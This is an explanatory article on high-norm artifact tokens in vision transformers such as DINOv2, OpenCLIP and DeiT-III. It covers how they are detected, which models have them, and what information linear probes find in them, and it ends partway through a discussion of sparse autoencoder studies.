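# High-norm artifact tokens and register tokens in vision transformers

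## What does a vision transformer compute, and what does its attention map show?

A vision transformer is a neural network that splits an image into small square patches and represents each patch by a vector, called a token. In many large vision transformers, a few of these tokens, mostly from plain background, become far longer than the others as they pass through the network. Researchers call them high-norm tokens, or outliers. They receive much of the network's attention, so the attention map has bright spots, called artifacts, where the image shows nothing of interest. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) described the effect and proposed register tokens as a remedy. These are extra learned inputs that belong to no patch and whose outputs the model discards.

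### From pixels to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, until then used mainly for language, to images by using image patches in place of words. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ gives $N = HW/P^2$ square patches of side $P$. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 × 16, gives 196 patches in a 14 × 14 grid. Each of these patches is a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The network multiplies that list by a learned matrix, the same for every patch, to produce the initial patch token, a vector with $D$ coordinates.

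That vector doesn't record where the patch came from, so the network adds a second learned vector, the position embedding, which is different for each slot in the grid. At the start of training, these embeddings carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the model has to learn which slots are neighbours.

The model adds a [CLS] token (short for "class") to the front of the sequence, bringing the total to 197 tokens. This token starts as the same learned vector for every image, and its final state serves as the summary of the whole image. Any information it gains about a particular image therefore comes from the patch tokens, through attention.

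A model's name gives its size and the side length of its patches. ViT-B/16 is the "Base" model with 16-pixel patches, and it has 12 layers, $D = 768$ and about 86 million parameters. "Large" has 24 layers, $D = 1024$ and 307 million parameters. "Small" has about 21 million parameters, and "giant", which comes up often in this subject, has 40 layers and 1.1 billion parameters.

### What one layer does

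Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each token separately, expanding it into a wider hidden layer (3,072 units in ViT-B), applying a non-linear function and projecting the result back to $D$ coordinates. Those hidden units are the "neurons" of the model. If $z$ stands for the tokens on entry, Dosovitskiy and colleagues' layer computes

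$$z' = z + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')).$$

The plus signs mean that each block adds its result to the token instead of replacing the token's content, so each token is a running sum of everything the layers have added to it. Researchers call this sum the residual stream.

LN is layer normalization, a method from *Layer Normalization* (2016). For a token $x$ it takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the token's own coordinates and computes, in the form that *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives,

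$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_j = \gamma_j \, \frac{x_j - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta_j,$$

where $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ are learned numbers for each coordinate. Multiply a token by ten and its normalized version stays the same.

The length of a token is its L2 norm, $\|x\| = \sqrt{x_1^2 + \dots + x_D^2}$, and a norm map shows the norms of all the patch tokens as an image. Each block computes its update from normalized tokens, so a token's length doesn't affect the update. If a very long token attracts attention, the cause must be its direction. But the update is added to the unnormalized token, so it changes the direction of a long token less than that of a short one. For example, an update of length 10 at right angles to the token turns a token of length 50 by about 11 degrees and one of length 500 by about 1 degree.

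### Attention, and why the weights must go somewhere

An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel (12 in ViT-B), and the block combines their outputs with a final linear map. Each head multiplies every normalized token by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The formula, from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

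with $d_k$ the number of coordinates in a key. For a single query $q$, the head takes the dot product with every key, divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to keep the scores from growing with the dimension, and turns the scores $s_j$ into weights

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}.$$

This last step is the softmax. The head's output for that query is the weighted sum of the value vectors, $\sum_j a_j v_j$.

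In a small example with $d_k = 4$, the query is $(2,0,2,0)$ and the four keys are $(1,0,0,1)$, $(0,1,1,0)$, $(0,1,0,1)$ and $(3,0,2,0)$. The dot products of the query with the keys are 2, 2, 0 and 10, and dividing them by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives the scores in the table. The last column repeats the calculation with the fourth score lowered to 0.

| Key | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight | Weight if the fourth score were 0 |
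|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.018 | 0.366 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.018 | 0.366 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.006 | 0.134 |
| 4 | 5 | 148.4 | 0.958 | 0.134 |

The key with the large score receives 96% of the weight. Each of the first two keys has the same score in both versions, but its weight differs by a factor of about twenty because softmax weights are positive and always sum to one. A token's weight can therefore fall sharply because a different token's score changed.

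Because its attention weights must sum to one, a head can't ignore every token, even when none is useful for a given image and query. Subtracting 100 from all four scores leaves the weights unchanged, since softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If a head would do best to add nothing, one way to come close is to put nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero.

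### The attention map

An attention map shows the [CLS] query's attention weights on the 196 patch tokens as a 14 × 14 image. It usually uses the last layer's weights, averaged over heads, as *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) does. Other papers show single heads, and the survey *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024) defines the map as the raw dot products of the [CLS] query with the patch keys, without a softmax.

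The table above applies to these maps because they are computed with the softmax, so one patch with a very high score darkens the rest of the map, including patches on the object whose own scores are unchanged. The map also leaves out the value vectors, so a bright patch may contribute little to the output. Whether the map explains anything about the output is a separate and disputed question.

### The models and their training signals

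Five families of models come up again and again, and the main difference between them is what they learn from.

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, a training method that uses images without labels. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same image. The student learns to match the teacher's output by minimizing $-\sum p_t \log p_s$, where $p_t$ and $p_s$ are the probability vectors that the teacher and student compute from their [CLS] tokens. This loss has no term for objects or their outlines. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. The teacher gets only large crops while the student also gets small ones, so the student often has to predict the teacher's output for a large part of the image from a small part.

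*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) keeps that loss and adds a second one on the patch tokens. Training hides some patches from the student, which must predict the teacher's output for them. Oquab and colleagues also scaled up to 142 million curated images and a giant model with 1.1 billion parameters, from which they distilled the smaller models.

OpenCLIP learns to match images with their captions, DeiT-III learns to predict human-assigned labels for ImageNet images, and MAE (masked autoencoder) learns to reconstruct the pixels of hidden parts of an image.

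### The tests

Most of the evidence in this field comes from linear probes. A researcher freezes the network and trains only a linear model on its tokens. If the linear model does well, the tokens already contained the information in an easily readable form. Three such tests have become standard, and papers on high-norm tokens mostly follow the protocol of Oquab and colleagues.

- **ImageNet classification.** The probe predicts which of 1,000 classes an image belongs to. The score is top-1 accuracy, the percentage of images where the first guess is right.
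- **ADE20k segmentation.** The probe predicts a class from each patch token, and the resulting coarse map is enlarged to full size. For each class, divide the area where prediction and truth overlap by the area that either of them covers; the mean over classes is the score, mIoU (mean intersection over union).
- **NYU depth.** The probe predicts the distance to the camera at each point of an indoor scene. The score is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), so lower is better. In the simplest version Oquab and colleagues attach the [CLS] token to every patch token first, which means that this probe has the image summary available as well as the local content.

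Segmentation and depth estimation are dense tasks, meaning they require a prediction for every place in the image. *DINOv3* (2025), the report on the next model in the line, still uses linear probes for both.

The fourth test involves no training at all. LOST, by Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021), in *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*, finds one object in an image from similarities between patches. It represents each patch $p$ by a vector $f_p$, its key from the last attention layer with all heads joined together, and then goes through these steps:

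1. Link two patches if $f_p^\top f_q \ge 0$, and count the links of each patch.
2. Take the patch with the fewest links as the seed.
3. Among the $k$ patches with the fewest links (typically $k = 100$), keep those with a non-negative dot product with the seed. These form the seed set $S$.
4. Put a patch $q$ in the mask if $\sum_{s \in S} f_q^\top f_s \ge 0$.
5. Keep the connected region of the mask that contains the seed, and draw a box around it.

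The second step assumes that patches of an object resemble each other more than they resemble the background, and that an object covers less area than the background. In an idealized image with 36 object patches and 160 background patches, each object patch has 36 links (counting itself) and each background patch has 160, so the seed is an object patch. Siméoni and colleagues note that the method can fail when an object fills most of the frame. The score is corloc ("correct localization"), the percentage of images where the box has an intersection over union above 0.5 with a labelled object.

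A single unusual background patch can make LOST fail, and this weakness turned out to matter. If one patch in the idealized background has a key that points away from all the other keys, that patch links only to itself. LOST therefore picks it as the seed, and the final box contains only that patch.

### DINO's clean maps and DINOv2's spots

DINO became famous for its attention maps. Caron and colleagues found that the last layer's [CLS] attention outlined objects, with different heads attending to different objects or parts, although the model was trained without labels. To measure this, they kept the patches that held 60% of the attention, treated them as a mask, and compared the mask with the true outlines in PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard set of annotated photographs. A small DINO model with 16-pixel patches reached an overlap of 45.9, against 27.3 for the same architecture trained with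 labels and 22.0 for one with random weights.

*Teaching Matters* (2022) ran a similar test at every layer of several models and found that MAE and two other self-supervised models could produce maps about as good as DINO's. Models trained on labels or captions did much worse in their later layers, but the gap was smaller in the early and middle layers.

One would expect DINOv2 to do at least as well, since it has more data, larger models and a loss that trains the patch tokens directly. It is clearly the stronger model on the standard probes.

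| Test | DINO | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-1 accuracy | 79.2 | 86.5 |
| ADE20k, mIoU | 31.8 | 49.0 |
| NYU depth, RMSE (lower is better) | 0.555 | 0.344 |
| LOST on PASCAL VOC 2007, corloc | 61.9 | 35.3 |

The first three rows come from Oquab and colleagues and compare the DINOv2 giant with much smaller DINO models. Size doesn't fully explain DINOv2's lead, because the smallest DINOv2 model also beats DINO on all three, with 81.1, 44.3 and 0.449. In the last row, DINO scores higher. Siméoni and colleagues measured the 61.9 with a small DINO model, while Darcet and colleagues measured the 35.3 with a large DINOv2 model they had trained themselves, after manually adjusting the similarity matrix, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. But these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of 26.6 points, since DINO's own score ranges only from 55.5 to 61.9 across the three vision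 transformers that Siméoni and colleagues tried. DINOv2's 35.3 is close to the 33.5 that LOST gets with a ResNet-50, an older convolutional network trained on labels.

DINOv2's attention maps were also worse. DINO's had followed the object, but DINOv2's had a few intense spots scattered over the background, and Darcet and colleagues saw similar spots in OpenCLIP and DeiT-III. LOST uses patch keys, not the [CLS] attention, so its failure suggests that the problem is in the patch tokens themselves rather than in how the [CLS] token attends to them. The norm maps support this, since the patches behind DINOv2's spots have far longer vectors than their neighbours, and DINO's norm map has no such patches.

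## What are high-norm tokens, and which models have them?

Darcet and colleagues identified these tokens by measuring the norm of every patch token at the network's output. In the giant DINOv2 model, most norms were between 0 and 100, and a small, separate group was far higher. The gap was wide enough that they chose a cutoff of 150 by hand and called every patch token above it a high-norm token. In a small set of images, 2.37% of the tokens were above the cutoff, which is about six of the 256 patch tokens in a 224 × 224 pixel image.

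Darcet and colleagues found that these tokens have roughly ten times the norm of other tokens in DINOv2. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024) found a ratio of 7.5 in *SINDER*, a paper on repairing the same model. Across 500 ImageNet images, the high-norm tokens had an average norm of 434.0, compared with 57.6 for the other tokens.

### When they appear

The tokens don't have high norms in the earliest layers. In the giant DINOv2, high-norm tokens separate from the rest around layer 15 of 40, and Wang and colleagues also saw no clear defects before that layer. Jiang and colleagues found that the norms jump at layer 6 of 12 in a base-size OpenCLIP model and at layer 17 of 24 in the large DINOv2. None of the three models has high-norm tokens in the first third of its layers.

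Darcet and colleagues found that the outliers appeared in DINOv2 only after the first third of training. They also compared six sizes of the model, from Tiny to giant, and found outliers only in the three largest (Large, Huge and giant). They therefore hypothesized that large, sufficiently trained models produce these tokens. Consistent with this, the DINOv3 team saw high-norm patches again, in the sky and other plain areas, when they scaled up to 7 billion parameters.

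The original evidence suggested that outliers depend on more than model size. Darcet and colleagues saw them in OpenCLIP and DeiT-III at base size, which is below the size at which outliers appear in DINOv2, and wrote that they couldn't fully determine which aspects of training produce them. Later papers tend to present outliers in small models as a correction of the original claim, which is only partly right because the size threshold was a finding about DINOv2.

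### Where they sit

Darcet and colleagues tested whether high-norm tokens tend to occur in plain areas by measuring the cosine similarity between each patch token and its four neighbours (1 means that two vectors point the same way). They measured it right after the patch embedding, before any attention, so that it reflected the pixels. The patches that later became high-norm tokens closely resembled their neighbours. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement on the giant model in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* and found that high-norm patches were about 2.5 times as likely as normal ones to lie in low-information areas.

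Plainness can't fully explain which patches become high-norm tokens, though. In a photograph with a large sky, a hundred or more patches may look nearly identical, but only a handful become high-norm.

Darcet and colleagues also found that high-norm tokens were more common near the border of the image than in the centre. At some grid positions, the token was above the cutoff in more than 20% of cases, against 2.37% overall. Their interpretation is that people put the object in the middle of a photograph, so the border tends to be background. A few months earlier, *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) had reported that extreme values in single coordinates of a vision transformer's tokens also gathered at the edges of the image, when averaged over the ImageNet validation set.

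In the official DINOv2 model, the map of positions also had vertical stripes, which Darcet and colleagues traced to how the code resizes position embeddings. DINOv2 has position embeddings for a 16 × 16 grid, but the small crops used in training have only 7 × 7 patches. The code therefore shrinks the grid of embeddings by bicubic interpolation, which computes each new value as a weighted sum of nearby old ones. The original code left out antialiasing, the smoothing normally applied during shrinking so that every old value contributes.

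Without antialiasing, each of the seven new embeddings in a row depends mostly on the one or two old embeddings closest to it, and the old embeddings in between contribute almost nothing. For example, with the bicubic weights used by the PyTorch software library, the fourth embedding in a row of 16 has a total weight of about 0.99 and the fifth about −0.15. During training, gradients flow back through the same weights, so the small crops train some embeddings strongly and others weakly or in the opposite direction.

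Darcet and colleagues sent equal gradients back through such an interpolation and got stripes like those in the map of positions. When they trained their own models with antialiasing, the stripes disappeared but the preference for the border remained. They also used different training data (ImageNet-22k instead of the 142 million curated images), so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the gradient pattern makes the resizing the likely cause of the stripes. The models without stripes also have high-norm tokens, so the resizing affects only where these tokens appear.

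### Choosing a cutoff

A cutoff of 150 works for the giant model because its two groups are so far apart, but it doesn't carry over to other models. Jiang and colleagues used 150 for DINOv2 and 75 for OpenCLIP. In the small DeiT-III model, Baxevanakis and colleagues found that most norms lie between 200 and 900, so a cutoff of 150 would label nearly every token an outlier. The absolute scale of the norms means little because layer normalization removes it before each block.

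To compare many models, Baxevanakis and colleagues instead used the 98th percentile of each model's norms as the cutoff for outliers. This solves the problem of scale, but it labels 2% of tokens as outliers in every model, whether or not their norms are unusually high.

Suppose a model's norms follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The 98th percentile is then about 60, so the rule picks out tokens with norms as little as a fifth above average. On 5,000 images with 37 × 37 patches each, it would label about 137,000 tokens as outliers in a model that has none. If 5% of a model's tokens did have very high norms, the rule would catch fewer than half of them. The rule works well for the DINOv2 giant because the true share there is close to 2%.

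Baxevanakis and colleagues found no artifacts in the small DINOv2 model's norm map, but the percentile rule still labelled some of its tokens "outliers". These resembled their neighbours less than normal patches did, the reverse of the pattern in the giant model. The simplest reading is that they are ordinary tokens whose norms fall at the upper end of an ordinary distribution. If so, neither the reversed pattern nor any other comparison of "normal" and "outlier" tokens in the small model is evidence about high-norm tokens.

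Wang and colleagues used a rule that can leave an image with no flagged tokens. High-norm tokens in the giant model point in nearly the same direction, which can be estimated from the network's weights. The rule measures how closely each token aligns with this direction and flags tokens whose alignment is more than four standard deviations from the image's mean. In a normal distribution, only about one value in 16,000 is that far from the mean, so an image without high-norm tokens would usually have no flags.

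The shape of the whole distribution of token norms is better evidence of whether a model has high-norm tokens than any count above a percentile, because two separate groups are hard to explain as ordinary variation.

### Which models have them

Baxevanakis and colleagues measured the norms at the output, before the final layer normalization, in a range of public models on 5,000 ImageNet validation images. The table combines their results with the earlier ones.

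| Model | Norms of the patch tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | no outliers | Darcet and colleagues; Baxevanakis and colleagues |
| DINOv2 Small and Base | no outliers | Darcet and colleagues; Baxevanakis and colleagues |
| DINOv2 Large | outliers from layer 17, few left at the output | Jiang and colleagues; Baxevanakis and colleagues |
| DINOv2 giant | two groups | Darcet and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |
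| OpenCLIP Base | two groups | Baxevanakis and colleagues |
| DeiT-III Small | one group with a long upper tail | Baxevanakis and colleagues |
| PVTv2-b0 | no separate high group | Baxevanakis and colleagues |
| PVTv2-b2 | two groups | Baxevanakis and colleagues |

The Base versions of OpenCLIP and DINOv2 have nearly the same architecture and about the same number of parameters, but OpenCLIP Base has a clear group of high-norm tokens, while DINOv2 Base has a narrow, symmetric distribution of norms. Training must therefore matter. OpenCLIP Base also has at least as many high-norm tokens as the much larger OpenCLIP Huge. The released DINOv2 models differ in training as well as size, because the smaller ones were distilled from the giant model. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) proposes one training-based explanation, which is coarse labels combined with unrestricted attention.

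Whether DeiT-III Small has high-norm tokens depends on whether a long tail of norms is enough. Bach, Bakker and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Registers in Small Vision Transformers* that it does have them. Baxevanakis and colleagues also list it among the small models with outliers, but their appendix describes a single peak with a tail from 900 to 1,400 and calls the result "visual noise rather than clear artifacts". The norm of a token at the far end of that tail is about 2.5 times that of one in the middle of the main range, compared with a factor of 7.5 in the giant. Baxevanakis and colleagues also give a mixed account of DeiT-III Medium. Their main text describes many artifacts in its norm map, but their appendix describes the map as noisy and without outliers.

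Researchers also disagree about DINOv2 Small. *Randomized-MLP Regularization Improves Domain Adaptation and Interpretability in DINOv2* (2025) claims that this model, too, repurposes background patches, although its clean norm map suggests otherwise. An observation by Baxevanakis and colleagues might help reconcile this claim with the norm map. In the last block of DINOv2 Small, some tokens have unusually long keys and unusually short queries and values. Most of these tokens have normal lengths at the output, so a norm map of the output would not reveal them.

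Baxevanakis and colleagues then tried two designs that depart from the standard vision transformer. PVT (Pyramid Vision Transformer) reduces the resolution of its token grid in stages, and Swin computes attention within small windows that shift from layer to layer. Both have some very long tokens in models with fewer than 90 million parameters, but these tokens only loosely resemble those in DINOv2. In Swin, the long tokens cluster on coherent regions of the image instead of isolated spots, and they resemble their neighbours only slightly more than other patches do. In PVTv2-b2, which has 25.4 million parameters, similarity to neighbours is close to zero for both long and normal tokens. The link between high norms and plain background therefore seems to be a property of standard vision transformers, and long tokens may not play the same role in the other designs.

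Some model families have no high-norm patch tokens at any size tested. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports uniform patch norms across scales for SiT and RAE, two types of transformers that generate images by removing noise step by step. Yet adding register tokens to these models produces high norms in the registers. These registers can't have taken over the role of high-norm patches, since the models had none.

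### Bright spots without long tokens

In the DINOv2 giant, the attention map and the norm map look almost the same. Darcet and colleagues accordingly used "artifact", "outlier" and "high-norm token" as if they meant one thing. Baxevanakis and colleagues showed that other models require a distinction:

- An **artifact** is a visible anomaly in a map, either the attention map or the norm map.
- A **high-norm token** is a patch token whose vector is far longer than the others in the same model.
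- A **high-attention token** receives an outsized share of the [CLS] token's attention, whatever its norm.

Their example is DINOv2 Large. Its attention map has strong bright spots, but its norm map is much cleaner. A patch that dominates the attention map can have an ordinary norm at the output, and they classify such a patch as a high-attention token, not a high-norm token.

The architecture allows this. Layer normalization removes a token's length before attention, as *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) illustrates for high-norm tokens, and a token of normal length could point in a similar direction to a long one.

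However, the disagreement in DINOv2 Large may have a simpler explanation. Jiang and colleagues found that the highest patch norm in the public version of the model drops in the last layer. This made outliers hard to tell from normal patches at the output, so they identified the outliers one layer earlier, at layer 22 (counting from 0 to 23).

The last layer computes attention from its input tokens, which are the outputs of layer 22, while the norm map uses the last layer's output tokens. A patch token could therefore have a very high norm when the [CLS] token attends to it and a much lower norm in the map. In that case, some of the high-attention tokens in DINOv2 Large would be high-norm tokens at the output of layer 22.

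Neither paper tests this, although it would be easy to look up the layer-22 norms of the patches that are brightest in the last attention map. The layer-by-layer maps of Baxevanakis and colleagues are inconclusive. They get worse after the middle blocks, improve for a few blocks and then fill with artifacts again, and a few high-norm tokens remain at the output.

*Understanding vision transformer robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (2026) reports many hot spots in irrelevant areas of DeiT-III Small's attention maps and suggests long training as a plausible cause, since the model is small. The spots resemble those of high-norm tokens, but attention maps without norms only establish that the model has high-attention tokens.

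Some artifacts involve neither unusual norms nor the attention map. In *Denoising Vision Transformers*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024) reduced each patch token to three numbers and displayed them as colours, which revealed grid-like patterns. The patterns appeared in small and base models, where they can't be detected by looking for extreme norms. They link the patterns to position embeddings because an all-zero input to DINOv2 produced a similar pattern, a DINOv2 model trained without position embeddings didn't have it, and the pattern stayed roughly in place in a video while the content changed.

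They also measured how strongly the tokens depend on their coordinates in the grid, using the maximal information coefficient, which runs from 0 (no dependence) to 1. Separating out the pattern lowered the score from 0.44 to 0.22 for DINOv2 and from 0.34 to 0.06 for DeiT-III.

Yang and colleagues take their results as evidence against the idea that only large models have artifacts. That follows if "artifact" covers both fixed patterns tied to position and the few tokens with very high norms whose locations depend on the image, but these are quite different phenomena. *What DINO saw* (2026), a study of position effects in these models, lists them as separate findings. It also notes that DINOv3 uses rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, whereas DINOv2 adds a learned vector to each token. High-norm patches still appeared in DINOv3, so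 they don't require learned position embeddings.

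## What information do high-norm tokens hold?

At the start of the network, a patch token contains only the pixels of its own patch and a position embedding. Darcet and colleagues used linear probes to test how much of this information high-norm tokens in DINOv2 still hold at the output, and whether they have gained information about the whole image.

### Probes for position and pixels

The position probe takes a single patch token and predicts its place in the grid. It predicted the exact place for 41.7% of normal tokens but only 22.8% of high-norm tokens. Its predictions were off by an average distance of 0.79 for normal tokens and 5.09 for high-norm tokens. Every patch token starts with position information, so the high-norm tokens must have lost it as they passed through the network, at least in a form that a linear model can extract.

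The pixel probe predicts the colours of a patch from its token. Its error was 18.38 for normal tokens and 25.23 for high-norm tokens, so high-norm tokens also hold less information about their own patch.

Darcet and colleagues trained one position probe and one pixel probe on all patch tokens, then compared the scores for normal and high-norm tokens. This weakens both results a little. About 98% of the tokens are normal, so each probe mostly fits normal tokens and could do badly on high-norm ones partly because they store the same information along different directions. A probe trained only on high-norm tokens would be a fairer test of what information they have lost.

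### Classifying an image from one token

To test for global information, Darcet and colleagues picked one normal or high-norm token at random from each image and trained a logistic regression classifier to predict the image's class from that token alone. They did this on 14 datasets with the giant DINOv2 and compared the results with a classifier trained on the [CLS] token. The table shows the accuracy on seven of the datasets.

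| Dataset | Normal token | High-norm token | [CLS] token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Places205 (scenes) | 53.1 | 55.1 | 66.4 |
| Aircraft | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Cars | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
| CUB (bird species) | 18.6 | 84.9 | 91.3 |
| Flowers | 59.5 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| PASCAL VOC | 70.8 | 89.7 | 89.1 |

Classifying images from a high-norm token is more accurate than from a normal token on all 14 datasets, and slightly more accurate than from the [CLS] token on two of them (PASCAL VOC and Caltech-101). Normal tokens also hold global information, which isn't surprising after 40 layers of attention, and a random one is enough to classify two thirds of ImageNet images correctly. But on aircraft, cars and birds, where the classes differ in small details, a normal token is nearly useless, while a high-norm token is almost as good as the [CLS] token.

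Darcet and colleagues don't explain why the gap is 62 points on Aircraft but only 3.2 on ImageNet. Later measurements suggest that the small ImageNet gap isn't typical. With the same giant model, Baxevanakis and colleagues got 68.33% from high-norm tokens and 50.04% from normal ones. With DINOv2 Large, Jiang and colleagues got 84.5% from a high-norm token, close to the 85.6% from the [CLS] token, and 73.3% from a patch at the centre of the image. That gap is 11 points, even though a central patch is more likely than a random one to lie on the object.

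### The replication

Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated all three probes on six models. In each cell below, the first figure is for normal tokens and the second for the 2% of tokens with the highest norms.

| Model | Exact position (%) | Mean distance | Pixel error | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 giant | 45.48 / 7.60 | 0.67 / 7.41 | 337 / 926 | 50.04 / 68.33 |
| OpenCLIP Base | 6.76 / 8.19 | 3.87 / 6.38 | 573 / 984 | 59.22 / 69.48 |
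| DeiT-III Medium | 7.53 / 7.05 | 4.29 / 3.88 | 801 / 1,506 | 69.18 / 78.96 |
| DINOv2 Small | 28.05 / 19.18 | 1.07 / 1.27 | 383 / 522 | 55.61 / 57.00 |
| Swin-S | 19.44 / 13.38 | 2.67 / 2.59 | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.12 / 76.16 |
| PVTv2-b2 | 37.84 / 100.00 | 1.21 / 0 | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.29 / 63.54 |

The results for the giant DINOv2 match the original findings on every test, with an even larger loss of position information. The pixel errors differ greatly from the original ones, probably because they are squared. Taking square roots gives 18.4 for normal tokens (from 337), almost exactly the original figure, and 30.4 for high-norm tokens (from 926), compared with 25.23 in the original.

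DINOv2 Small is a useful control because its top 2% of tokens by norm are probably ordinary. They score about the same as the rest on ImageNet but noticeably worse on the position and pixel probes, so a gap on these local probes doesn't by itself show that a model has repurposed any tokens. DINOv2 giant stands out because its gaps are much larger.

The results for OpenCLIP Base are less clear. As expected, its high-norm tokens classify images better than normal tokens and reconstruct pixels worse, but they score slightly higher on exact position. Their mean distance from the true position is worse, however, and at 6.38 it is also worse than the 5.35 that a probe would get by always guessing the centre of the grid. Baxevanakis and colleagues count this model as support for the original finding, although they write that they give exact position priority over distance, and the exact position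 result counts against that finding.

The mixed result may be because high-norm tokens are more common in some positions than others. In DINOv2 they are more common near the border. If the same is true in OpenCLIP, a probe could detect that a token is high-norm and predict a position near the edge where such tokens are common. That prediction would be right more often than chance and far off when wrong, which is the pattern in the table. The token would then contain no information about its position beyond the fact that it is high-norm.

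The same problem could affect the replication's perfect position score in PVTv2-b2. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute the score to the convolutions in this design, which keep each token tied to its location, and they show that accuracy rises steadily with a token's norm. But normal tokens pass through the same convolutions and reach only 37.84%. PVTv2-b2 has a final grid of 7 × 7, so the top 2% of tokens by norm amounts to about one per image. If that token nearly always sits in the same corner, a probe can score close to 100% by detecting its high norm. A map of where these tokens lie would show whether this is happening.

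The evidence that high-norm tokens hold less local and more global information than normal tokens is strong for the DINOv2 giant and fairly strong for OpenCLIP Base. There is none for PVTv2-b2, where high-norm tokens classify images worse than normal ones, or for Swin-S, where they reconstruct pixels slightly better. In DeiT-III Medium, high-norm tokens reconstruct pixels worse and classify images better, as expected, but they differ little from normal tokens in predicting position, which even normal tokens do poorly.

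### Do the tokens depend on the image?

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that high-norm tokens in the same giant model "primarily contain no input information", local or global. They found that these tokens point in almost the same direction whatever the image shows. In 500 ImageNet images, the average angle between two high-norm tokens in the same image was 3.1 degrees, compared with 72.8 degrees for all patch tokens. When they averaged the high-norm tokens in each image and compared these averages across images, the angle was 5.5 degrees. Consistent with their conclusion, they could also predict the shared direction from the network's weights, without any image.

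High-norm tokens must still differ between images in ways a classifier can use, because a classifier that received the same vector for every image would get 0.1% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, not 69.0%. The angles between the tokens leave room for a lot of information. Two vectors with the high-norm tokens' average length of 434, at 5.5 degrees to each other, differ by a vector of length about 42, while an entire ordinary token has a length of 57.6. The differences between images are small only relative to the large component that the tokens share.

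Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, worked out why the two methods disagree. They studied a giant DINOv2 trained with register tokens, so the registers have the high norms instead of the patches. One register had by far the highest norm for every image, and its average cosine similarity between images was 0.9989 at the penultimate layer. By Wang and colleagues' reasoning, this register would also be independent of the image. But Lappe and Giese found that a few extreme coordinates dominated the vector and therefore the cosine.

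A small example shows how this happens. Take two tokens from different images,

$$a = (500, 10, 0), \qquad b = (500, 0, 10).$$

The vectors $a = (500, 10, 0)$ and $b = (500, 0, 10)$ have a dot product of 250,000 and each has a squared length of 250,100, so their cosine similarity is $250{,}000 / 250{,}100 = 0.9996$, an angle of 1.6 degrees. Without the shared first coordinate, they are $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 10)$, which are at right angles. A linear probe with weights $(0, 1, -1)$ ignores the shared coordinate and gives $+10$ for $a$ and $-10$ for $b$. If the last two coordinates differ between image classes in this way, the probe classifies perfectly even though the cosine similarity is almost 1.

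Like the probe, the network can give the giant coordinates little weight, because keys and values are linear maps of the token with learned matrices. Layer normalization also helps, as Lappe and Giese showed by plotting the same coordinates before and after it. Dividing the token by its standard deviation scales every coordinate equally, so the change in proportions must come mainly from the learned factors $\gamma_j$. Suppose that $\gamma$ for the first coordinate is 1/500 of its value for the others. Ignoring the subtraction of the mean and the added $\beta_j$, the attention block then receives vectors in the proportions $(1, 10, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 10)$, which have a cosine of 0.01.

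Both sets of measurements are valid, because a high cosine similarity does not imply a lack of information. Lappe and Giese demonstrated this only for registers, and their result shows only that such tokens can carry information about the image. The classification probes show that high-norm patch tokens do carry it.

### Breaking the tokens into features

Two studies from 2026 used sparse autoencoders to try to describe the contents of high-norm tokens in more detail. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and rebuilds each token as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then look at which images or patches activate each feature.

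In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) applied this to three image encoders from CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP reproduces. They first took two crops of the same image, offset by one patch in each direction. The patches in the overlap have identical pixels in both crops, but their position embeddings and a strip of their surroundings differ. In CLIP ViT-B/16, this small change moved the attention on high-norm tokens by about 5.4 patches on average, compared with 2.5 for other tokens, so whether a patch becomes high-norm depends on much more than its own pixels.

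Ro and colleagues then scored every feature by how far its activations move between the two crops. The features that move most are far more active on high-norm tokens (83.45 on average in ViT-B/16, against 1.66 on other tokens), which they take as a sign that high-norm tokens hold global information. The argument is partly circular. High-norm tokens change place between the crops, so any feature that is active only on them will get a high score, even if it encodes only the direction they all share.

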